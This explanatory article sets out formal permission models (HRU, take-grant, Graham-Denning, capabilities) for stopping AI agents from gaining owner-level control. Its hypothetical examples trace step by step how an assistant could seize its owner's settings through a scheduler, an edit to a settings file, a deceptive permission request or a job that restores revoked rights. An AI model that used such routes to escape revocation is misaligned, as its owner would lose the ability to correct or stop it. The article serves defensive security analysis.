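# Keeping AI agents from gaining their owners' control: formal permission models and the evidence for them

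## What owner-level control is, and three ways an agent could gain it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions are calls to tools, which are operations such as reading a mailbox, writing a file or running a command. Many agents can also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a task. Somebody has to give the agent access to accounts and files, decide how far that access goes, and keep the ability to revoke it. The security problem is that an agent might use its access to take control of those decisions.

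For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents on live servers for two weeks and encouraged twenty researchers to try to break them. They define an agent's owner as the human operator who first configures it, administers the environment it runs in, and can modify or revoke its permissions. An organisation can also be an owner. A non-owner is anyone else who deals with the agent. The provider, the company that supplies the language model, shapes the agent's behaviour through training but is not its owner.

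Owner-level control is the power to change who may do what, including the agent's own permissions and the owner's ability to revoke them. An agent can have a lot of access without having this control. If it can delete every file on a computer, it can do great damage, but its owner can still revoke its access. With owner-level control, even an agent that starts with very little access can grant itself every other permission and stop the owner from revoking them.

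### Permission, authority and the right to change rights

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "principal" to mean an entity that a system grants access to and can hold accountable. A person, an agent, a subagent and a scheduled program can all be principals. A permission is a kind of access that the rules give a principal directly, such as reading one file.

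Authority is wider than permission and covers everything a principal can bring about. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates this with a password file that Alice may read but Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file without having permission. In an example from Karp (2026) that is closer to an agent's tools, a user has permission to call a service, and if the service updates a database in response, the user has authority to make that update. *Permission and Authority Revisited*, by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), proposes formal definitions of both, with separate bounds for what a principal has now and what it may eventually have.

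Some permissions let their holder change other permissions. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) introduced the access matrix, a table with a row for each principal and a column for each object, whose cells list the rights held. Unlike "read" and "write", the "owner" right lets a principal change the table by adding rights to that object for anybody. Lampson noted that a program under test might remove the access of the debugger supervising it, a risk much like the one an agent's owner faces. He proposed a "protected" mark that stops one owner from removing another's access.

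A right to change permissions can itself be granted or removed by someone with a higher-level right. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user, O'Hara, could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara may change the record of who has access, then whether O'Hara may change who may change that record, and so on.

A system can store the matrix by column, as access control lists, or by row, as capabilities. An access control list belongs to an object and names the principals who may use that object. A capability belongs to a principal and is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that the choice affects who can edit rights. In every list-based system they knew, some principal has an owner or edit attribute on an object and can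 rewrite that object's whole list, whereas a principal with capabilities manages only its own.

They also defined ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program that Ana starts can open any file that Ana can open, so, as Miller and Shapiro point out, a game of Solitaire can search its user's mail for information to sell without breaking any rule of the operating system.

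Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another principal. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, where an agent acts for someone without constraints, from delegation of a subset of actions or resources and delegation that holds only under stated conditions. Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may shrink but never grow. Bucci, Caballero and Karp write in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that delegates "cannot pass more than they hold". Usually they should pass on far less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a subagent that has to summarise something and should not inherit write permission.

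Software outside the language model has to apply these rules, because text in an email can make an agent act on a stranger's instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A reference monitor is software outside the model that checks every action before it takes effect. Irvine, who taught computer security at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traces the concept to a 1972 report. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. An agent's monitor can be a separate process that handles every tool call and whose rules the agent cannot modify, as in *Causality Laundering* (2026). Anthropic likewise says that written instructions influence what the language model in its coding agent Claude Code tries to do, while the surrounding software controls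 what it is allowed to do.

### Ana's assistant

Suppose Ana owns an assistant that reads her mail, writes files in her home folder, starts subagents and queues scheduled jobs. A settings file lists what the assistant may do. Scheduled jobs run with Ana's rights, because her computer's ordinary scheduler starts everything under her account. Her access matrix looks like this.

| Principal | Mail | Home folder | Job queue | Permission settings |
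|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read, send | read, write | add, remove | read, change |
| Assistant | read | read, write | add | none |
| Subagent | none | read | none | none |
| Scheduled job | read, send | read, write | add, remove | read, change |

The assistant has no right over the permission settings, but it could still gain control in at least three ways. An auditor who looked only at the assistant's row would miss them and conclude that Ana alone is in control.

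In the **direct route**, software mistakes the assistant for Ana. Lampson's remedy for impostors was to have the system attach the sender's identity to each message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. This works as long as the assistant has its own identity. If it runs under Ana's account, or uses a browser in which she is logged in, the system attaches Ana's name to everything the assistant does, so the assistant passes a check for the owner's identity.

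The assistant can also mistake a stranger for Ana. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. An outsider who uses Ana's display name in a chat may get the assistant to use every power it has. If the assistant has gained owner-level control, the outsider can gain it too.

An agent can gain owner-level control through delegation if a subagent or job it starts has more permissions than it does. Suppose the assistant can't change the settings itself but may add jobs to the queue, and those jobs may change the settings. The assistant can then queue a job that adds a line to the settings file. It passes on no right that it lacks, because the job gets its extra permissions from the scheduler. This makes the scheduler a confused deputy, a program led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. In the standard example, a user tricks a compiler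 into overwriting a billing file. The same problem arises with a subagent if the software starts it with Ana's permissions instead of a subset of the assistant's.

Real agents have such tools. OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Shapira and colleagues used, includes a tool for scheduling jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, those jobs keep running after the original chat or task ends. The same page advises owners to deny both the scheduling tool and the tool for starting subagents to any agent that handles untrusted content. Ana's assistant has both tools, and it reads mail, which is untrusted content.

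In the **side-effect route**, an allowed action also changes the permissions. Ana's assistant may write in her home folder, which contains her settings file, so it can change the permissions without a subagent, job or false identity. The matrix has separate columns for the folder and the settings, but because the settings file is inside the folder on the disk, permission to write files there includes authority to change permissions.

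OpenClaw's tool for reading its configuration is available only to owners and cannot change it. But the documentation warns that giving an agent access to a broad folder, such as the home directory, can expose the configuration files to its file tools. An optional setting confines most file operations to the agent's workspace. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats anyone who can modify the configuration files as a trusted operator. Together, these pages imply that an agent with write access to a folder containing those files has an operator's power, regardless of the permissions set for it. Anthropic's Claude Code guards against this with a list of protected paths, including the folder where it saves its permission rules. In most modes, it never automatically approves writes to those paths.

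Changing an agent's instructions does not give it owner-level control. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own instruction files by design, which changed what they would try to do but not the limits on them. But some of them also had administrator rights on their machines, so they already had owner-level control of those machines.

### What the owner needs to rule out

The goal is that no allowed sequence of steps leaves the agent able to change its own permissions or block Ana from revoking them.

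"Allowed" means that the system's rules permit the step, whoever takes it, so steps by subagents, scheduled jobs and tools count along with the agent's own. A break-in through a software bug is not an allowed step, but Bucci and colleagues note that agents have exceeded their authorization by exploiting vulnerabilities. A guarantee about allowed steps therefore helps only if the software confines the agent to them. "Able" refers to authority, so a change that the agent can bring about through the scheduler is as bad as one it can make itself.

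Ana's own decisions need separate treatment because she can always choose to hand over her settings, and if that counted as a step in the sequence, no system with an owner could meet the goal. But an owner's decisions can be hard to separate from an agent's actions, because agents ask for things. When a Claude Code user answers a request to run a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the software typically saves a new rule to a settings file, so the user makes a change that the agent prompted. OpenClaw goes further and lets agents request configuration changes through a dedicated tool. Restricted runs need a human's approval for these changes, while a run with "Full Access" gets permitted changes without a prompt. Whether "Full Access" meets the goal depends on whether the permitted changes include the agent's own permissions.

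Revocation also has to apply to everything the agent has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that keep running unnoticed after someone terminates the agent that launched them. Ana's assistant could schedule an hourly job that restores any of its permissions she has removed. She would then have lost control of the assistant, even though the table would still list her as the only owner.

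The condition "the agent is not marked as owner" is therefore much too weak, because it describes only one cell of the matrix at one moment. In Ana's table it is true at the start of all three routes, and with the hourly job it stays true permanently. Miller and Shapiro distinguish the permission Bob has now, which anyone can look up, from the permission he may eventually gain, which also depends on the behaviour of everyone who might grant it. Nobody can predict the eventual permission in general, but one can sometimes calculate a cautious bound that gives either a "maybe" or the reliable "no" that an owner needs. Security theorists call the formal version of this problem the safety question, which is whether any sequence of allowed steps can give a principal a certain right to a certain object.

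### What different kinds of evidence can show

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorized use a negative requirement. It is hard to prove that a system meets it, because one must show one has anticipated every possible threat. They added that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may produce false confidence in the whole system. Both remarks apply to the evidence about agents, which ranges from pure mathematics to incident reports.

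A theorem about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a system, covers every sequence of steps in that model, including those nobody has thought of. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states a theorem that no chain of delegation can exceed the original grant, provided that each delegation is an attenuation and an enforcement point verifies its credential. Ana's scheduler violates the first condition, so the theorem doesn't protect her, though it is still true. Definitions prove nothing alone, but they determine what there is to prove. *Bounded Agents* (2026), for instance, defines a chain from a human through agents to a tool, with infrastructure outside the agent narrowing the scope at each link.

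Token designs put such limits in the credentials that agents pass to one another. A service can then check cryptographically that nobody has loosened the limits along the way, but a service that skips the check gets no protection. Model checking, an automatic search through all the states of a finite formal model, would suit Ana's example. It could find the exact steps by which the assistant reaches the settings file, or establish that no such steps exist in a system of that size.

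Machine-checked proofs bring the mathematics closer to the program that runs. For example, the policy engine in *Tether* (2026) is written in the proof language Lean so that the verified policy compiles directly into the monitor. Whether the policy is the right one remains open. *Agenra* (2026), which also has a verified core, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy, and Ana's policy has no rule about the settings file's location.

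Observing running agents can refute a claim that a system is safe, but no number of weeks without an escalation can establish one. One recorded escalation can be enough to refute the claim for the system in which it happened because, as Shapira and colleagues remark, a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. Controlled experiments add rates, such as how often an attack succeeds with and without a monitor, but only for the attacks the experimenters thought to try.

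## Proving that a right can never be acquired

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, formalized the safety question and proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system. But an owner needs an answer for only one system. Sometimes a proof of a few lines is enough, and fast algorithms exist for several families of systems.

### Configurations and commands

A configuration is a snapshot of who holds which rights. It consists of a set S of principals, a set O of objects and an access matrix. Every principal is also an object, so one principal can hold rights over another. The rights come from a fixed, finite list.

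Only commands can change a configuration. A command has a name, parameters, conditions and a body. Each condition tests whether a certain right is in a certain cell, and none can test whether a right is absent. If every condition is true, the body runs once from top to bottom, without loops or branches. The body can use six primitive operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a principal, create an object, destroy a principal and destroy an object. Commands can run in any order, with any principals and objects as their parameters.

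The simplest example that Harrison and colleagues give is a system in which processes, meaning running programs, share files. In slightly condensed notation, its commands are:

```
CREATE(p, f):       create object f
                    enter own into (p, f)

CONFER_r(p, q, f):  if own in (p, f)
                    then enter r into (q, f)

REMOVE_r(p, q, f):  if own in (p, f) and r in (q, f)
                    then delete r from (q, f)
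```

Here r can be "read", "write" or "execute", but not "own". If Sam creates a file called Data and confers "read" on Joe, Joe can read Data but can't pass the right on, because CONFER tests for "own".

### A proof that nobody gains "own"

Let f be any file that exists at the start. The claim is that the set of processes that own f never changes, whatever commands run.

The proof is by induction on the number of commands. After zero commands the claim is trivially true. Suppose it is true after n commands, and consider the next one:

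- CREATE enters "own", but only in the column of a new file. It can't reuse the name f, because f still exists: no command in this system destroys files.
- CONFER enters "read", "write" or "execute", so it leaves every "own" entry alone.
- REMOVE deletes one of the same three rights, so it also leaves "own" alone.

The claim is therefore still true after n + 1 commands, and so after any number. This argument covers infinitely many command sequences, with any number of processes and files. It also shows that an owner can't lose "own" and so can always use REMOVE. The argument doesn't depend on anyone behaving well, because even an owner who wanted to give "own" away would have no command to do it.

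A claim that a right can never be acquired has to name a file that already exists. Harrison and colleagues call a configuration unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it. The file system is therefore unsafe for "own" from the start, because CREATE always gives the creator "own" over the new file. So is any system where programs own what they create, however well it protects existing files. Ana needs to ask the narrower question of whether the assistant can ever gain the right to change this particular settings file.

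The proof can fail even for a named object. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that programs often identify a configuration file by its name and create one if it is missing. Suppose the file system had another command that let a process destroy a file it did not own. The process could then destroy the configuration file, create another with the same name and own it, so the first case of the induction would fail.

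### Adding a file write to Ana's system

Ana's assistant, from the previous section, may write in her home folder but has no right over her permission settings. This example ignores the job queue for now and treats "change" over the settings as the "own" right. Whoever holds "change" can grant and remove ordinary rights such as "read", "write" and "send". A holder can also remove someone else's "change", but no command adds "change" to any cell. Ana is the only holder at the start, and the induction above shows that she remains the only holder.

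This description leaves out the location of the settings file, which is inside the home folder. To include it, give the folder a row of its own and put a right called "contains" in the cell (home, settings). Harrison and colleagues likewise treated files as a special kind of principal when they described Unix. One more command then represents a file write that edits the settings:

```
EDIT(p, d, s):      if write in (p, d) and contains in (d, s)
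                    then enter change into (p, s)
```

The assistant can now take control in four steps.

| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EDIT(assistant, home, settings) | The assistant gains "change" over the settings |
| 2 | CONFER_send(assistant, assistant, mail) | The assistant can send mail as well as read it |
| 3 | REMOVE_change(assistant, Ana, settings) | Ana loses "change" |
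| 4 | REMOVE_write(assistant, Ana, home) | Ana can no longer use EDIT to get "change" back |

The trace is one instance of a more general result. After running EDIT once, the assistant can make any series of permission changes that Ana could make, because the commands she would use test for "change", not for her name. In this system, write access to the folder therefore amounts to ownership of the settings.

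Suppose Ana moves the settings to a separate folder where only she can write. The induction must now prove both that only Ana holds "change" and that only Ana holds "write" on any folder that contains the settings. Every command must preserve both conditions. A command for moving files could break the second by bringing the settings back into the home folder. Ana could also break it by using CONFER_write to give the assistant write access to the new folder.

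A proof can cover a side effect like this only after someone has noticed it and written it down as a command. The original proof for Ana's system was correct, but it was about a system without EDIT.

### Why no algorithm works for every system

The impossibility proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any computer. It uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. A head sits over one cell, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move the head. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

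Harrison and colleagues encode the machine in a matrix by using one principal for each tape cell that the head has visited. Symbols and states become rights. If cell 2 contains X, principal s2 holds the right X over itself. If the head is over that cell and the machine is in state q, s2 also holds q over itself. Each principal holds "own" over the next one, which keeps the cells in order, and the last principal holds a marker right called "end". A tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the head over the second cell, becomes this matrix:

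| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Each line of the machine's table becomes a command. Suppose that in state q, with X under the head, the machine writes Y, changes to state p and moves left. The matching command applies to two neighbouring principals when the second holds both q and X over itself. It replaces those two rights with Y and gives p to the first principal. In the matrix above, s2 ends up with Y and s1 with W and p.

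A move to the right works the same way unless the head is at the rightmost cell visited so far. In that case, another command creates a new principal, gives it the blank symbol, the new state and the "end" marker, and makes the previously last principal its owner.

The matrix always contains exactly one state right, so at most one command can run at any moment, and the matrix must change in step with the machine. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide every safety question could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

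Tripunitara and Li found a small gap here. A machine that starts in its final state takes no steps, so nothing leaks, but one can check for that case first. They also proved that no general algorithm can answer the narrower question, which names a principal, an object and a right. If one existed, running it on every existing principal and object, plus one stand-in for all those not yet created, would settle the broader question.

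Fixing the set of commands doesn't always make safety decidable. Harrison and colleagues encoded a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, in one fixed system, and no algorithm can sort all of that system's starting configurations into safe and unsafe.

None of this prevents a proof about a particular system and starting state, like the one for the files. Harrison and colleagues compared the situation to programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can write a grammar for one language and prove that the grammar is unambiguous. They thought their theorem should not discourage anyone trying to verify an operating system.

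If no command can create things, the matrix has a fixed size, so a finite search of its states, as in model checking, will eventually give an answer. A real machine's finite resources also make the question decidable. But even without commands that create things, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and no limit on time.

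A similar-sounding theorem concerns how agents behave. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, proved that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to some given dangerous one. That problem too becomes PSPACE-complete when context, values and running time are bounded. The file proof covers everything the commands allow without predicting what any process will do, so an agent's unpredictability doesn't weaken it.

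Designers can also choose rules that an algorithm can check. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that obtain resources from outside providers and may gain new powers with them. It cites the 1976 result and deliberately uses a finite set of registered conversions and a decidable test for whether a new resource may join the agent's existing authority.

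### Commands with one operation

Harrison and colleagues found one class of systems for which an algorithm can decide whether a right can ever be acquired. In these systems, every command performs a single primitive operation. A command can't both create an object and give someone rights over it, so every new object starts with no rights attached, and one new principal can stand in for all the others. Deletions also seem not to matter, because no command can test for a missing right.

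The shortest path to a leak then consists of "enter" commands, possibly after one creation, and each adds a right that was not there before. If there are g rights, and the system starts with |S| principals and |O| objects, the path has at most g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 steps. Ana's full table has six rights, four principals and eight objects (including the principals), so the limit is 271 steps. An algorithm could in principle try every sequence up to that length, and for any fixed set of commands there is a much faster method. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm may need exponential time.

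Harrison and colleagues admitted that the class is too narrow for practical use. Even their file example falls outside it, because its CREATE command has two operations.

The proof also contained an error, which Tripunitara and Li found reproduced in several textbooks. Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks whenever a command enters it into a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand. Suppose a system has one principal that holds the right r over itself, one command that deletes r and another that enters it. Deleting r and then restoring it counts as a leak, and no leak is possible without the deletion, so deletions can affect whether a right leaks. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof with a larger limit on the number of steps, and the problem is still NP-complete.

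They found a second error in the method Harrison and colleagues used to turn a question about a named object into one about a right in general. The method gives wrong answers if, for instance, the object doesn't exist yet or is destroyed and re-created.

Tripunitara and Li argue that a better definition calls a system unsafe only if a right can turn up in a cell that lacked it at the start. This is closer to what people usually mean by "unsafe", and it makes the original proof about one-operation commands correct. But it can miss a failure of revocation. If Ana removes the assistant's access to her mail and an hourly job restores it, the definition doesn't count this as unsafe, because the assistant had that access at the start. To detect the failure, she has to take the configuration just after the revocation as the new starting point.

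### The take-grant rules

Researchers responded to the undecidability result by fixing a small set of rules in advance and looking for an algorithm that suited them. The best-known outcome is the take-grant model, a formal model that represents a system as a graph. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it with two kinds of vertices, principals that can act and passive objects that can't. An arrow from x to y carries the rights that x holds over y. Besides ordinary rights there are two special ones, "take" and "grant", and a principal x can apply four rules:

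- **Take:** if x has "take" over y, x can acquire any right that y holds over something else.
- **Grant:** if x has "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x holds over something else.
- **Create:** x can create a new vertex and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it holds over another vertex.

Suppose first that every vertex is a principal and all of them cooperate. Then x can acquire a right over y exactly when some vertex s holds that right at the start and a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows connects x to s. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. For example, if Bob has "take" over Alice, he can still pass a right to her. Alice creates an object and holds "take" and "grant" over it. Bob takes her "grant" right over the object and uses it to give the object the right he wants to pass, which Alice then takes.

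Passive objects can't help in this way, so the direction of an arrow matters when a path runs through them. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the full condition in terms of islands and bridges. An island is a group of principals connected directly by "take" and "grant" arrows. A bridge joins principals through passive objects, either by "take" arrows that all point the same way or by "take" arrows that lead inward from both ends to a single "grant" arrow. Sharing is possible if islands and bridges form a route from x to s. If x is passive, the route must begin at a principal that can deliver the right to x, and if s is passive, the route must end at a principal that can take the right from s.

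This condition refers only to the starting graph, so an algorithm never has to simulate the rules. A new vertex connects to the old graph only through its creator, and no rule can add a right over an existing vertex unless some vertex already holds that right over it. One search of the starting graph is therefore enough, and its running time grows linearly with the number of vertices and arrows, even though the system may create any number of new vertices. The 1988 report attributes this partly to each rule having only one operation, but "create" adds both a vertex and an arrow. Bishop (1990) correctly says in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the rules are not limited to one operation each.

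Sharing includes cases where an owner knowingly gives a right away. Snyder defined theft more narrowly, as a thief x getting a right it lacked at the start without any original holder granting it. Theft is possible exactly when some vertex s holds the right at the start and x can acquire "take" over s. If x is passive, a principal that can deliver rights to x must acquire "take" over s instead.

Ana's scheduler makes a good small example. It runs jobs with her rights, so it has "take" over Ana. The assistant can hand things to the scheduler, so it has "grant" over the scheduler. The graph has three arrows:

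```
assistant --grant--> scheduler --take--> Ana --change--> settings
```

The assistant lacks "change" and Ana holds it. The scheduler already has "take" over Ana, and a "grant" arrow connects the assistant to the scheduler, so the assistant can acquire "take" over Ana too. Theft is therefore possible, in five steps:

1. The assistant creates an object, v, and holds "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The assistant grants the scheduler the right "grant" over v.
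3. The scheduler grants v its own right, "take" over Ana.
4. The assistant takes "take" over Ana from v.
5. The assistant takes "change" over the settings from Ana.

Ana does nothing in these steps, but the assistant and the scheduler both have to act. Snyder showed how to calculate the smallest number of participants needed for any graph.

Without the arrow from the scheduler to Ana, theft would be impossible, because nothing could ever acquire "take" over her. Bishop generalizes this by requiring that no "take" arrow point at any principal, so "create" must also be restricted to keep it from adding one. To protect Ana, the scheduler should run each job with the rights of whoever queued it. The take-grant rules have also been the basis of machine-checked proofs about the operating-system kernel seL4.

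### Schemes in which ownership can change hands

The file example is easy to analyse partly because nobody can transfer "own", but many real systems let owners transfer it. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) give an algorithm for deciding safety in a scheme by Graham and Denning, which they believe was the first to leave permissions to owners' discretion. Some researchers had concluded from the 1976 theorem that safety was undecidable for all such systems, which Li and Tripunitara call a myth.

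In the Graham-Denning scheme, an owner can grant rights over an object, share ownership of a passive object or transfer ownership. Some rights carry a copy flag, which lets the holder pass them on. Each principal also has exactly one owner, except for a universal principal at the top. Whoever owns a principal can destroy it and then inherits everything it owned.

The algorithm receives the right, the object and the principal in question, along with a list of trusted principals who will not start any changes. If the principal already holds the right, or could hold it in copyable form and does, the answer is "unsafe" at once. Otherwise the algorithm mainly looks for three dangers:

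- The object doesn't exist yet, so an untrusted principal could create it and grant rights over it.
- An untrusted principal holds a copyable version of the right.
- An untrusted principal owns the object, or owns its owner, or stands anywhere higher in the chain of owners.

These checks take at most cubic time in the size of the input. Li and Tripunitara's longer report adds a quartic-time result for the scheme that underlies permissions in most relational databases.

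The third danger applies to subagents. If an assistant owns a subagent that owns a permissions file, the assistant can destroy the subagent and inherit the file. Ana's settings pass this check as long as every principal above them is trusted. But the scheme has no command like EDIT, so a "safe" result from the algorithm would not cover a settings file in the wrong folder.

### Trusted principals and deceived owners

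One objection to these analyses is that they assume a conspiracy. They let every principal do anything the rules permit, so they may report dangers that will never arise. In the five-step theft, for example, the scheduler has to hand over its power to use Ana's rights, which a well-written scheduler would never do. Ana is even less likely to help a program take over her computer.

Harrison and colleagues anticipated this and suggested deleting trusted principals from the matrix before asking the safety question. Li and Tripunitara reply that this is a mistake, because a trusted principal can serve as an intermediary without starting any changes. In the graph above, deleting Ana also removes the arrow from her to the settings. Nobody then holds "change", so the system passes the analysis, even though the theft required no action from her. The correct procedure is to keep trusted principals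 and all their rights in place, and to rule out only the changes that they would start.

That procedure still requires a good reason to trust each of them. Trusting the scheduler rules out step 3, but the scheduler in Ana's original system runs whatever the assistant puts in its queue. It can therefore cause the harm while working as designed, as a confused deputy does.

The same problem arises with Ana herself. Assuming that she starts no dangerous change means assuming that nobody can trick her into one, yet agents regularly ask their owners for permissions. Snyder's definition of theft allows for some deception. The owner never grants the stolen right itself but may help in other ways, since she "could be duped". In his example, the owner grants the thief "take" over a third vertex, which gives the thief a way to reach the owner's rights.

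An assistant could deceive Ana without mentioning her settings. Suppose she has moved them to a separate folder and the assistant asks for write access there to tidy up old files. If she agrees, it can run EDIT. The safety proof has to cover this case, so it should assume that Ana may use every command an agent's request could lead her to approve. The file example passes this stricter test for "own" because no command can grant that right. Ana could get similar protection if approving an agent's request could never grant write access to the settings folder. She would then need a separate procedure, which the agent can't use, to hand over administration of the system.

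Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, apply this kind of separation to agents that handle data shared between companies. Their agents can draft access policies but can't publish them. Publication requires a single-use approval, which a separate service issues after a human has reviewed the exact draft. If agents can't obtain this approval themselves, and every data-sharing agreement uses the policy the provider has stored, no sequence of agent actions can change the published policies. The safety question is then easy to answer, because publishing is the only operation that could change those policies and agents can't perform it.

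But a human may still approve a harmful draft, and Lee and Lee say their proposition covers the smaller half of the system's security. They tested 90 edits prepared in advance and found that 75 would change permissions or duties if published without a filter. Six of them changed only how the system classified a data field. Reclassifying a consignee's identity as a public trade fact, for example, would expose it without altering a word of the policy. A program that compared the old and new policies flagged none of the six, so they would have gone to ordinary review, where such an edit looks like a corrected label. Lee and Lee propose treating every classification as part of the policy and sending any change to two reviewers, but they had not yet built the registry this requires.

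## Capabilities and the confused deputy

Even a scheduler that works as designed can run a harmful job with Ana's rights. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described the same failure in a compiler and blamed it on separating a file's name from the permission to use it. Capabilities combine the two and also make it possible to prove that a program can never reach the settings, whatever it does.

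### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The case happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file called SYSX/STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX. That directory also contained the billing records, SYSX/BILL. A user learned this name and gave it as the name of the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

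The operating system's check worked correctly. The compiler did have permission to write in SYSX. It also ran with the permissions of whoever had started it, which it needed for putting output in that person's own files. No way of combining these two permissions gives the right result:

| Rule for writing a file | User's own file | SYSX/STAT | SYSX/BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler's licence must cover it | refused | allowed | allowed |
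| The user's permissions must cover it | allowed | refused | refused |
| Either is enough (Tymshare's rule) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Both are necessary | refused | refused | refused |
| What Tymshare needed | allowed | allowed | refused |

The licence covers both files in SYSX and the user's permissions cover neither, so a rule that uses only these facts must treat the files alike. A narrower licence, for SYSX/STAT alone, would protect the bills, but a user could still name SYSX/STAT as the debugging file. To prevent that, the operating system would have to allow one write to SYSX/STAT and refuse another by the same program.

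Hardy also considered putting checks in the compiler, but it couldn't refuse to write to all other directories, because people have good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, since some users have legitimate access to it. Refusing SYSX/BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Noticing this would have required examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

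Tymshare's first fix was a system call for "switching hats" that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each file. A request to open SYSX/BILL with the user's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

With capabilities, the staff give the compiler a reference to the statistics file at installation. A user who wants debugging output supplies a reference to the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler writes statistics through its own reference and debugging output through the user's. A user who has no reference to the billing file can't supply one, and the operating system no longer has to work out whose permission applies.

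Miller and colleagues describe a simpler version in which the compiler writes the bills itself, so it has to keep its access to SYSX/BILL. Capabilities still help, because the compiler can use its own reference for billing and the user's for debugging. But it has to keep track of which reference is for which purpose. If it tried every reference it held until one worked, a user could confuse it again.

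Ana's scheduler could work the same way. The assistant would attach the references each job needs, and the scheduler would run the job with only those references instead of Ana's permissions. Since the assistant can attach only references it holds, a queued job could do no more than the assistant itself.

Delegation can reintroduce the confused deputy problem if one grant covers many resources. The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, gives the example of permission to query several resources. Each request must name the resource separately, and that name may come from someone else. They propose that the holder create a narrower delegation, covering one resource, and use it for the request.

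### Four ways to obtain a reference

The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces capability systems to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In their design, each running program has a list of capabilities that the operating system protects, and the program refers to a capability by its position in the list. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, restated the design as a set of rules for objects, which may be files, tools or whole programs. An object consists of code and the references it holds. It can affect another object only by sending a message along a reference, and the message can include other references.

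Miller gives the objects human names. Bob can obtain a reference to Carol in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
- **Parenthood:** Bob creates Carol, and at that moment nobody else has a reference to her.
- **Endowment:** Alice, who holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob and gives him a copy from the start.
- **Introduction:** Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing her reference to Carol.

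Unlike the take-grant rules, these rules don't let anyone take a reference from an object whose code doesn't hand it over. Even Carol's creator can't share her with someone the creator can't reach.

The rules lead to a short proof about Ana's settings. Divide all the objects into two groups, with the assistant in one and the settings in the other, and suppose that no reference crosses between the groups in either direction. Then no step can create a crossing:

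- A new object gets its first references from its creator, so they all point into the creator's group. Only the creator has a reference to the new object, which therefore joins the same group.
- In an introduction, the sender holds references to both the recipient and the object it passes, so all three belong to one group.
- Dropping or rearranging references creates no new ones.

By induction, the groups stay separate forever. The assistant never gets a reference to the settings, and it can't change them through another program, because messages travel only along references. The proof doesn't depend on the assistant's code, so it holds even if an attacker wrote that code.

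In practice Ana needs references to both the assistant and the settings, so she could later give the assistant a reference to the settings even if no path of references leads from it to them at the start. The proof therefore also requires that nobody outside the assistant's side, meaning everything the assistant can reach, ever sends a reference to an outside object into that side. The same induction then shows that the assistant never gets a path to the settings.

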